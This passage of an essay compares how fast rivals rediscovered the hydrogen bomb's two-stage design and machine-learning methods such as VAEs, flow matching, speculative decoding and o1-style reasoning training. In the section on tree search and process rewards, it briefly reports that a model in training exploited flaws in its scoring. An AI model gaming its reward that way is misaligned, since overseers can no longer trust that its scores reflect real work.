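The researchers also searched the foreign press. They borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945, but found only one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Teller's without explaining it. The physicist Zhou Guangzhao noticed that photographs of nuclear missiles often showed long cylinders, whereas a layer-cake bomb would be a large sphere. The photographs gave them good reason to doubt the layer cake but did not show what to build instead.

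In September 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to design a larger layer-cake bomb on the computers there. One day a programmer entered the wrong amount of fuel, and the calculation gave an explosion of three megatons. When the others traced the mistake, they saw how much depended on compressing the fuel. Yu realised that the energy of a fission bomb could provide that compression, and calculations in the first days of November supported him. This was 14 years and eight months after the American report.

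China tested the two-stage principle at low yield on 28 December 1966 and a full 3.3-megaton bomb on 17 June 1967. Given the Soviet data, Zhang's claim that China did this without foreign help is too strong, but there is no sign that anyone gave China the two-stage idea. Fallout is an unlikely source of the idea, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963.

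### France

France was the last of the five countries to discover the two-stage design, although it tested its first fission bomb in February 1960, more than four years before China. Its physicists also had powerful American computers and knew the rough size, weight and yield of the American weapons at NATO bases.

Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, blame the government for France's slow progress. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966. During those years the Defence Ministry repeatedly refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research because it wanted fission warheads for aircraft and submarines. France also had no means of analysing fallout from other countries' tests. President de Gaulle accepted the slow pace until he realised that China might get ahead. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

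Michel Carayol, a quiet engineer at Limeil, found the answer in early April 1967. He described it in a note so brief that hardly anyone saw the design's importance, and Billaud regrets not reacting well to it himself. Nobody developed the design until September, when a meeting put it on the 1968 test list alongside two rival designs.

Two weeks later a tip arrived from Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb work in the 1950s. French officials saw that it matched Carayol's design and dropped the other two. France successfully tested the design on 24 August 1968.

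In 1996 a French magazine reported this under a headline saying that France had stolen the secret. According to Billaud and Journé, Cook himself approached the French military attaché in London. They think he almost certainly had official approval, because Britain wanted to join the Common Market and de Gaulle stood in the way. Cook had begun showing interest in the French work in early 1967, and at some point he advised the French to look for something simpler. That advice was too vague to give Carayol his idea, even if it reached him in time.

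Billaud estimates that the September tip saved only a month or two, because simulations would soon have shown that the rival designs were wrong. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since he had lost his post at Limeil and wanted his colleagues to get the credit they deserved. His estimate may also be too low, because the same organisation had neglected Carayol's note for five months and might have been slow to abandon the wrong designs.

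### How much of each lag was the missing idea?

| Country | First fission test | Two-stage idea | First full two-stage test | Idea: years behind US | Test: years behind US | Years from fission to two-stage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | March 1951 | November 1952 | – | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | January 1954 | November 1955 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | Late 1955 to April 1956 | November 1957 | About 5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
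| China | October 1964 | November 1965 | June 1967 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

A country needs a working fission bomb before it can test a two-stage one, so much of the delay came from starting late on fission. China was 19 years behind the United States in testing its first fission bomb but less than 15 years behind in testing its first two-stage bomb. Britain narrowed the gap by about two years between the two tests, and the Soviet Union narrowed it by one. Only France fell further behind, by a little over a year.

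The last column also shows how much a government's priorities mattered. China went from a fission bomb to a two-stage bomb in less than three years, partly because its theorists had started before the fission bomb was ready. France took more than eight years, and its government hardly tried for the first six.

Once governments made the hydrogen bomb a priority, their scientists found the two-stage idea fairly quickly. It took about 13 months after Truman's order in the United States, at most 21 after the Cabinet's decision in Britain, nine after February 1965, when the Chinese government approved a target date, and 15 after de Gaulle's demand in France. There is no comparable starting date for the Soviet Union. These figures understate the difficulty, because scientists had already done years of preliminary work. With that background, a determined programme seems to have needed one or two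 years to find the idea, far less than the roughly fifteen years by which China and France lagged behind the United States.

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible did not make the followers much faster than the Americans by the same measure. They still had to find out which design worked, and the layer cake looked plausible for a long time. The knowledge probably mattered more for persuading governments that the search was worth paying for.

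Computing power doesn't explain the order in which countries succeeded. The Chinese computers were so unreliable that physicists had to check the results by hand, yet China finished before France. At Limeil, one section head wanted all the available computing time for a new program, but Billaud rightly thought the physicists needed a concept rather than a better simulation.

All five countries went from the idea to a full test in 17 to 23 months, so materials and engineering caused less delay than one might expect. But each had already spent years building the industry for its fission bombs, and a country without that industry would have taken much longer.

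All five countries that had tested a fission bomb by 1964 found the two-stage idea by 1967, so finding it took less rare genius than Bethe supposed. But the United States had it nearly three years before the Soviet Union, its closest rival, and sixteen years before France. The Soviet discovery ended the American lead over the Soviet Union, but France remained behind because the Soviets kept the idea secret too.

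In the constant-rate model of rediscovery, an idea that everyone eventually finds can still give a long lead. If four rivals each find the idea at a rate of 0.1 a year, the first finds it after two and a half years on average. But any particular rival takes ten years on average and has a one in five chance of still lacking it after sixteen.

The actual lags averaged just under ten years, but this match is partly luck. China and France did not search seriously for most of that time, which is the main reason the United States kept its lead over them for so long. It could not have counted on as long a lead over a rival that already had fission bombs and was determined to find the two-stage design.

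## Machine-learning methods published by several groups within weeks

Unlike the governments that built hydrogen bombs, which hid the two-stage idea from one another, machine-learning researchers published almost all their methods until the early 2020s, and many still do. They usually post a paper first on arXiv, a public server that records the day of submission, so anyone can measure the gap between two groups' papers to the day. For the three well-known methods below, the gaps ranged from about three to nine weeks.

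### Variational autoencoders, 2013–2014

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns to generate data such as images. The first network, the encoder, converts an image into a short list of bell curves, each with a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*. The program draws a random number *z* from each curve, and the second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to produce an approximation of the image. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises curves that differ greatly from the standard one, with mean 0 and spread 1. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers from the standard curve into new images.

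The random draw makes training difficult. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how a small change in each setting would alter the error. This method requires a formula at every step, but a random draw is not a formula in *μ* and *σ*. The reparameterisation trick replaces the draw with two steps.

1. Draw a number *ε* from the standard bell curve, which does not depend on the network.
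2. Compute *z* = *μ* + *σε*.

The result has the same distribution as before, but a small rise in *μ* now raises *z* by the same amount, and a small rise in *σ* changes *z* by *ε* times that rise.

Suppose *μ* = 3, *σ* = 1 and the error is *z*². The average error is *μ*² + *σ*², so its true rate of change with *μ* is 2*μ*, or 6. The trick estimates this rate as 2*z*, which is 7 if *ε* is 0.5 and 5 if *ε* is −0.5. An older and more general method, REINFORCE, multiplies the error by (*z* − *μ*)/*σ*² and gives about 6.1 and −3.1 for the same two draws. Both methods are right on average, but the variance is 4 with the trick and 222 with REINFORCE, so REINFORCE needs about 55 times as many draws for the same precision.

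Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. The DeepMind group derived general rules for passing derivatives through bell-curve variables, and allowed several layers of these variables and correlations between them. Both groups tested their models on the same collection of handwritten digits.

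The DeepMind paper cites Kingma and Welling's and says the two groups worked simultaneously. A later version of the Amsterdam paper also calls the DeepMind work independent. The DeepMind group had seen the Amsterdam paper before posting its own, so the claim of independence rests on the authors' word. It is believable, because four weeks over Christmas is very little time to develop a more general theory and run the experiments. The groups did follow each other's publications. Kingma and Welling cite a paper Wierstra had co-written that October on a related method for binary variables.

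Both groups were trying to improve on the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which trained an encoder and a decoder together but with two objectives that did not combine into a single consistent one. Other researchers had come close. Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau used the key rules for Gaussian variables in 2009, and Alex Graves applied them to large neural networks in 2011. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) credits Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla with a third independent introduction of the trick, in 2014.

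The underlying estimator is much older. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces it, under the name infinitesimal perturbation analysis, to work by Ho and Cao in 1983. The estimator had been available for thirty years when two groups built the same kind of network around it within a month. By then many more people wanted to train large networks with random variables inside them, and they had fast enough processors to do it.

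Variational autoencoders are still used, often to compress images so that another model can work on the smaller version. *Malliavin Calculus as Stochastic Backpropogation* (2026) describes the trick as crucial for training them stably.

### Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants, 2022

By 2022 the leading image generators were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. They were slow because they needed many steps. That autumn three groups published a simpler method.

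1. Take a random noise pattern *x*₀, a training image *x*₁ and a random time *t* between 0 and 1.
2. Mix them to get *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the noise to the image, at the constant velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀.
3. Show a neural network *x*ₜ and *t*, and train it to output that velocity.
4. To make a new image, start from fresh noise and repeatedly take a small step at the velocity the network gives.

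For an image with a single pixel of brightness 10 and a noise value of 2, the mixture at *t* = 0.25 is 4 and the velocity is 8.

Different pairs of noise and image can produce the same mixture, so the network cannot determine which pair was used. For example, a line from −1 to 11 and a line from 1 to 9 both pass through 5 at *t* = 0.5, with velocities of 12 and 8. If both are equally likely, the network learns the average, 10. All three groups proved that if the network learns these averages exactly, the moving points have the same distribution as the mixtures at every moment. The points therefore finish with the distribution of the training images, rather than as a blur of many images.

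Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) used this recipe in *Flow Straight and Fast* and called it rectified flow. They treated it as a way to turn any collection of data into any other, and used it to turn human faces into cat faces as well as noise into images. They also retrained the network on its own results, each paired with the starting point that produced it, which straightens the paths until a single step gives a good image.

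In *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (2022), Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden allowed any smooth path between the two points. Their default path uses a cosine and a sine. At the halfway time in the one-pixel example, it has a value of about 8.5 and a velocity of 8.9, compared with a value of 6 and a velocity of 8 on the straight path. They also showed how to adjust the path to shorten the journey.

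Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, began with a cloud of noise that shrinks to a small width *s* around one training image. If *s* is zero and the path is straight, the method is the same as rectified flow. Other paths reproduce diffusion models, so the group could compare straight and diffusion paths with the same network. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the straight path gave better images and needed 138 evaluations of the network per image, compared with 187 for the diffusion path.

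| Paper | Posted in 2022 | Path | Velocity the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7 September | (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁ | *x*₁ − *x*₀ |
| Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden | 30 September | cos(π*t*/2)*x*₀ + sin(π*t*/2)*x*₁ | (π/2)[cos(π*t*/2)*x*₁ − sin(π*t*/2)*x*₀] |
| Lipman and colleagues | 6 October | (1 − (1 − *s*)*t*)*x*₀ + *tx*₁ | *x*₁ − (1 − *s*)*x*₀ |

The three groups, one at the University of Texas at Austin, one at New York University, and one at Meta and the Weizmann Institute, had no authors in common. The two later papers describe the others as concurrent. All three groups submitted their papers to ICLR 2023, and its late September 2022 deadline probably explains part of why the papers appeared so close together. The groups may have had the idea months apart and written it up for the same date.

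The groups also had the same recent papers to build on. Researchers had known since 2018 how to define a generative model by a velocity, but training one required simulation that took a lot of computation. Work in 2020 showed that diffusion models could run as a smooth flow without randomness. A training method from 2011 used a simple target for each example in place of an average that nobody could compute, and Lipman and colleagues say they drew on it.

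Some researchers had nearly reached the method before 2022. Noam Rozen and colleagues used a straight-line mixture in 2021, but their version needed integrals that were hard to estimate for large images. That same year, Stefano Peluchetti proved a result that implies the main theorem of flow matching. Ben-Hamu, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Normalizing Flows and Probability Paths on Manifolds*, tried general paths, but their training signal was biased. Four of them then wrote the flow matching paper with a fifth researcher, repairing their own earlier attempt.

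Researchers now treat the three methods as one, usually called "flow matching". *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits all three papers and lists uses in images, video, speech, proteins and robotics. *FLOWR* (2025) applies the method to the design of drug-like molecules. A common form, used in *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026), is the straight-line path of rectified flow. None of the groups could have kept the method to itself for long in late 2022, even if it had not published.

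### Speculative decoding, 2022–2023

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a full run of the model, and much of that time is spent fetching the model's parameters from memory. Checking several proposed tokens in one run therefore takes little longer than generating one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes the tokens and the larger model checks them.

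1. The draft model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run.
3. The program goes through the guesses in order. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the program accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If it accepts every guess, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

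Suppose there are three possible next words.

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, *q* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Large model, *p* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of accepting the guess | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of replacements | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The draft model guesses "cat" 60% of the time and the program accepts half of those guesses, so "cat" appears 30% of the time, matching the large model's probability. The program rejects and replaces the other half, which make up 30% of all draws. Two-thirds of the replacements are "dog", which adds 20 points to the 30% of cases where the draft model guessed it, for a total of 50%. The rest are "fox", which rises from 10% to 20%. A poor draft model slows the process but doesn't change the output probabilities, which are exactly those of the large model. If the program accepts 70% of guesses, as here, and the draft model guesses four tokens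 at a time, each run of the large model yields about 2.8 tokens on average.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) appeared on 30 November. The method made T5-XXL, a Google language model, two to three times faster. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) followed 64 days later, on 2 February. There, the method made the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times faster.

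This is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about rivals, because the first team worked at Google and the second at DeepMind, which had the same parent company. Chen and colleagues describe their work as concurrent and independent, and they probably started before the first paper appeared. But the teams had similar models and similar costs to cut, and they could have shared ideas in conversation.

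Earlier methods had also guessed several tokens and then checked them. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey of the subject, cites blockwise parallel decoding, which Google researchers published in 2018. Such methods typically kept a guess only if it matched, or nearly matched, the large model's first choice. The new step was an acceptance rule that also works when the model picks its tokens at random. The rule adapts rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics.

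Researchers are still extending the method. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) has the draft model prepare its next guesses while the large model checks the previous ones.

### Backpropagation, 1970–1986

All three methods depend on networks trained by backpropagation, which researchers took much longer to rediscover. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general technique in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos worked out much the same technique for statistical models in a 1974 Harvard thesis, and published its application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each reported the method in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a paper in *Nature* in October 1986.

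Werbos's thesis came four years after the first thesis and eleven years before the reports of 1985. Although nobody was keeping the method secret, few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published an influential critique of them in 1969, and hardly any of those few would have looked in a thesis on rounding errors. When interest revived in the 1980s, three groups published the method within about two years.

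The revival increased the number of groups searching. Faster computers probably also raised each group's chance of finding the idea, because they made the method worth trying. The two effects can't be separated using this history, but it shows that open publication is not enough to make lags short.

The field is now much larger. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 22,423 papers submitted to the main track of one AI conference, about 251 million pairs. The organisers were looking for duplicate submissions, so the comparison does not count independent discoveries. But with so many researchers reading the same papers, they probably often arrive at the same ideas independently.

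### Attempts to count convergence

The three modern methods are famous partly because several groups found them, so they cannot show what share of machine-learning methods are multiples. Recent studies address this question indirectly.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) searches all of science for pairs of papers from the same year that later researchers used in similar ways, and finds 18,417. The researchers checked 80 papers by hand. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries whose authors mentioned the other group's work, and another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. Counting similar papers automatically would therefore greatly overstate independent discovery.

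Two studies from 2026 test how far the existing literature determines what researchers publish next. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that proposed 103 hypotheses using only papers available on 1 January 2026. Another AI model judged that 40 of them appeared in papers published later that year. The share ranged from 17% to 67% across topics, so some topics are much more predictable than others.

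*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives less support to the idea that the next step is obvious. AI-written proposals tended to differ from the real papers of 2026 in their choice of mechanism, but came much closer on problems and motivations. The two results are compatible if the literature makes it fairly clear what to work on but leaves several ways to do it. Neither study measures how often human groups converge, and AI models may share tendencies that make them poor stand-ins for a rival laboratory.

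### What publication dates leave out

In each of the three modern cases, the second group had probably done most of its work before the first paper appeared. If the first group had stayed silent, it would have gained a few weeks or months. This can be estimated from the dates only because the second group was so close. Slower groups could read the published work, so, as with older multiples, there is no record of how long they would have taken on their own.

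Three groups could reach flow matching in the same autumn because all of them had read the 2020 papers on diffusion models. If one laboratory had kept that earlier work private, its rivals would have had to rediscover several steps instead of one. The cases therefore show that groups with the same open literature can converge within weeks, but not how long an idea would stay private if its owner published neither the idea nor the work that led to it. OpenAI's 2024 work on reinforcement learning for reasoning is a closer test, because the company showed the results but withheld the method.

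## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1, 2024–2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In this writing, called the chain of thought, the model may try an approach, check it and start again, sometimes over thousands of words. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its training method. About four months later, two Chinese companies matched the scores of the full version of o1 and published their methods.

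### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. According to OpenAI, o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for this training or let the model think longer about each problem.

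On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. The full o1, which OpenAI had described but not yet released, solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

The announcement left out the reward rule, the training problems, the learning algorithm and the amounts of computation. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the model's raw chains of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. But it printed several of o1-preview's chains as examples, and its staff continued to discuss the model publicly. In an October 2024 talk that shared the announcement's title, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three OpenAI researchers discussed how reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into steps and correct errors.

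### The followers

Rivals soon advertised similar products. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, updated its Kimi chatbot to "think and reflect", according to Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. The update also expanded Kimi's online search, so it is weak evidence that Moonshot had already trained a model the way OpenAI had; the models below are better evidence.

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024, one attempt |
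|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |

DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview on this exam within ten weeks. The full o1 took longer to match. OpenAI reported a score of 74.4% for it in September, and the December version scored 79.2%.

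The 2024 exam was already on the web when these companies trained their models, so some of the models may have learned from the answers. On the 2025 exam, which students took after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 had roughly caught up with o1, though it also trailed on a set of PhD-level science questions and on one of two software-engineering tests.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

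In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to answer questions. They then trained it to produce a version called R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples.

1. Give the model a question with a known answer, and ask it to write out its reasoning before answering.
2. Collect 16 attempts at the question.
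3. Award 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for following the required layout. For programming problems, run the code on a set of tests.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The fourth step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in February 2024. It gives each attempt *i* an advantage, *A*ᵢ, calculated from its reward *r*ᵢ and the rewards of the whole group:

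*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The update makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the second and third less likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

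Two further terms keep training stable. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned it carefully, so GRPO was more a convenience than the decisive idea.

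R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, with about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody rewarded the model for checking its work, but it came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of cleaned-up chains of reasoning, most of them adapted from R1-Zero's output. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

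### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also rewarded correct final answers, after first training the model on a small set of long worked solutions. Their method also subtracts the group's mean reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. This difference matters most for hard questions, where few attempts succeed.

| Result | R1, right answer | R1, wrong answer | k1.5, right answer | k1.5, wrong answer |
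|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 attempts right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 of 16 attempts right | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

DeepSeek's rule counts a right answer to the harder question 2.65 times as much as a right answer to the easier one, while Moonshot's counts it 1.75 times as much.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also handled the length of their models' reasoning differently. Moonshot rewarded short correct answers more than long ones, to keep the model's answers from becoming needlessly long. DeepSeek let the chains of thought grow. Late in R1-Zero's training, it doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and the model's scores then jumped.

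### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

When o1 appeared, many outsiders guessed that it relied on a more elaborate technique, either tree search or a process reward model. Tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose its Go moves, explores many possible continuations and follows the promising ones. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The second guess was reasonable because OpenAI had published research on such models in 2023.

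DeepSeek tried tree search and process reward models and gave up both. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and when the team limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The network that guided the search by judging unfinished answers was also hard to train. With process reward models, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether a step was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

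Moonshot used neither technique. Du and colleagues argue that a long enough chain of thought can replace a search, because the model can write down an idea, reject it and return to an earlier one within a single text. They also left out a network that predicts the value of unfinished attempts. Such a network would penalize a wrong step even if the model later corrected it, and they wanted the model to learn to notice and correct its errors.

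Guo and colleagues gave a similar reason in a later version of their paper. A model that often revises its early work is hard to judge halfway through.

DeepSeek's failed attempts are good evidence that OpenAI had not revealed its method. Like the physicists who studied layer-cake bombs, DeepSeek's researchers knew that a solution existed but still had to find out which design worked.

### What reasoning training was worth

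The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much extra ordinary training would have produced the same improvement.

1. Fit a curve that relates the computation used to train OpenAI's ordinary models to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Find the amount of computation at which the curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide it by the amount used for GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably made o1.

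A company without reasoning training would have needed about nine times as much computation to get the same scores on the PhD-level science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, Epoch AI put the multiple at around ten, with individual results between one and a hundred.

The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also combines the gains from training with the gains from longer thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it thinks at length, and Epoch AI attributed about half of that model's gain to the longer thinking and half to the training. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

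Training a base model to reason was cheap. Epoch AI thought o1 had probably needed less than 20% more training computation than the model it came from. In January 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported a lower cost of $294,000, for 147,000 hours of processor time. That is about 5% of the roughly $6 million it spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, but any company that could afford a strong base model could also afford to turn it into a reasoning model.

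### How independent were the followers?

R1 and k1.5 look like a classic case of simultaneous invention. Two companies announced similar models on the same day and posted papers describing similar methods two days later. Neither could have copied the other's paper, and DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that it did its own work. The announcements may have fallen on the same day partly because both companies had reason to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday at the end of January.

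But both January papers describe rediscoveries prompted by o1. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement for the general approach, and the first version of DeepSeek's paper credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. Moonshot may also have learned from DeepSeek's November preview and Alibaba's QwQ, which both showed users their full reasoning. By December, anyone could study the kind of reasoning that OpenAI had hidden. The two papers are therefore evidence of how fast a capable laboratory can follow a successful product, but not much evidence of how soon either laboratory would have found the method unaided.

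#### What the launch gave away

In its announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the method behind its better model and promised that more training and more thinking would keep improving the results. It also printed examples of successful chains. This gave rivals a stronger hint than hydrogen-bomb designers got from the first American test, which revealed nothing about the design.

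OpenAI also could not easily have sold o1-preview while hiding how much better it was than GPT-4o, because customers were paying for the improvement.

#### What rivals already had

Most of the ingredients were public before o1 launched in September 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on launch day, described o1 as an extension of a trick from a May 2022 paper, which improved a model's answers by telling it to "think step by step". STaR, a method also from 2022, trained a model further on those of its own chains of thought that reached the right answer. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared.

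The goal was also widely known. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of the model's developers, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Several groups were therefore probably already looking for a way to combine them.

Better base models also made the idea easier to find. Early in the project, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. These small models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work well on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A laboratory that tried it a few years earlier might reasonably have concluded that the method was a bad idea.

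Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that base models, including the one behind R1, sometimes generated text that questioned and revised their own answers before any reinforcement learning, though this did not reliably lead to correct answers. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen a behavior the models had already learned from ordinary text, which helps explain why such a simple reward was enough and why several companies succeeded so quickly.

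#### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, news reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train R1. If DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, R1 would be partly the result of a leak rather than a rediscovery.

DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It admitted that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In a *Nature* news article reprinted by *Scientific American*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the denial as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the denial was true, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the method worked without copying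 from OpenAI's models.

The dates support DeepSeek's account. Its base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the OpenAI answers in that data came mostly from older models that did not reason at length. Copying o1's reasoning later would also have been difficult because OpenAI hid it.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning would work on a model that had never seen o1's output. It used a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 could have influenced its training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own question-answering version. So the method worked, although the score was far below R1's.

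Guo and colleagues' sentence about this experiment probably means that Alibaba's model predates o1's launch. Their stated purpose was to use a base model free of o1's influence, and they also tested the result on the 2025 exam. The sentence could also mean that they ran the experiment before the launch, in which case part of their work would be a blind rediscovery.

#### Staff movement

There is no public evidence that anyone who worked on o1 joined DeepSeek or Moonshot before January 2025. Google's Flash Thinking is weaker evidence of independent work than the two Chinese papers, because researchers often move between Google and OpenAI, and Google did not publish the method behind the model.

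### How long OpenAI was ahead

Measured from the launch, OpenAI led the first comparable preview by 69 days and the models that matched the full o1 by 130 days. But OpenAI had the idea before it had a product, and it is hard to date when its private lead began.

The earliest useful clue is a November 2023 Reuters report that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. The model could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had been renamed Strawberry, which was also the nickname for o1. Counting from the November 2023 report, OpenAI was about 12 months ahead of DeepSeek's preview and 14 months ahead of R1 and k1.5.

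A year is a reasonable estimate of OpenAI's lead on the basic idea, but the actual lead could have been shorter or longer. The Q* of 2023 may have used a rather different method, in which case OpenAI's lead with the method behind o1 was shorter. Rivals may also have had working models for some time before they released them. The lead could have been longer because OpenAI's researchers must have had their result before journalists heard of it.

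Nearly ten of those 12 months passed before the launch, and no competitor released a comparable model in that time, although the press had reported the rumours and DeepSeek had a large enough base model from May 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model only ten weeks after the launch. Base models were improving throughout, so the launch cannot explain all of the change, but it probably shortened OpenAI's lead considerably.

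The followers had caught up with o1, but OpenAI was still ahead. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1 and k1.5 appeared, it had announced o1's successor, o3, which scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME.

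## Mathematical proofs by rival AI laboratories in 2026

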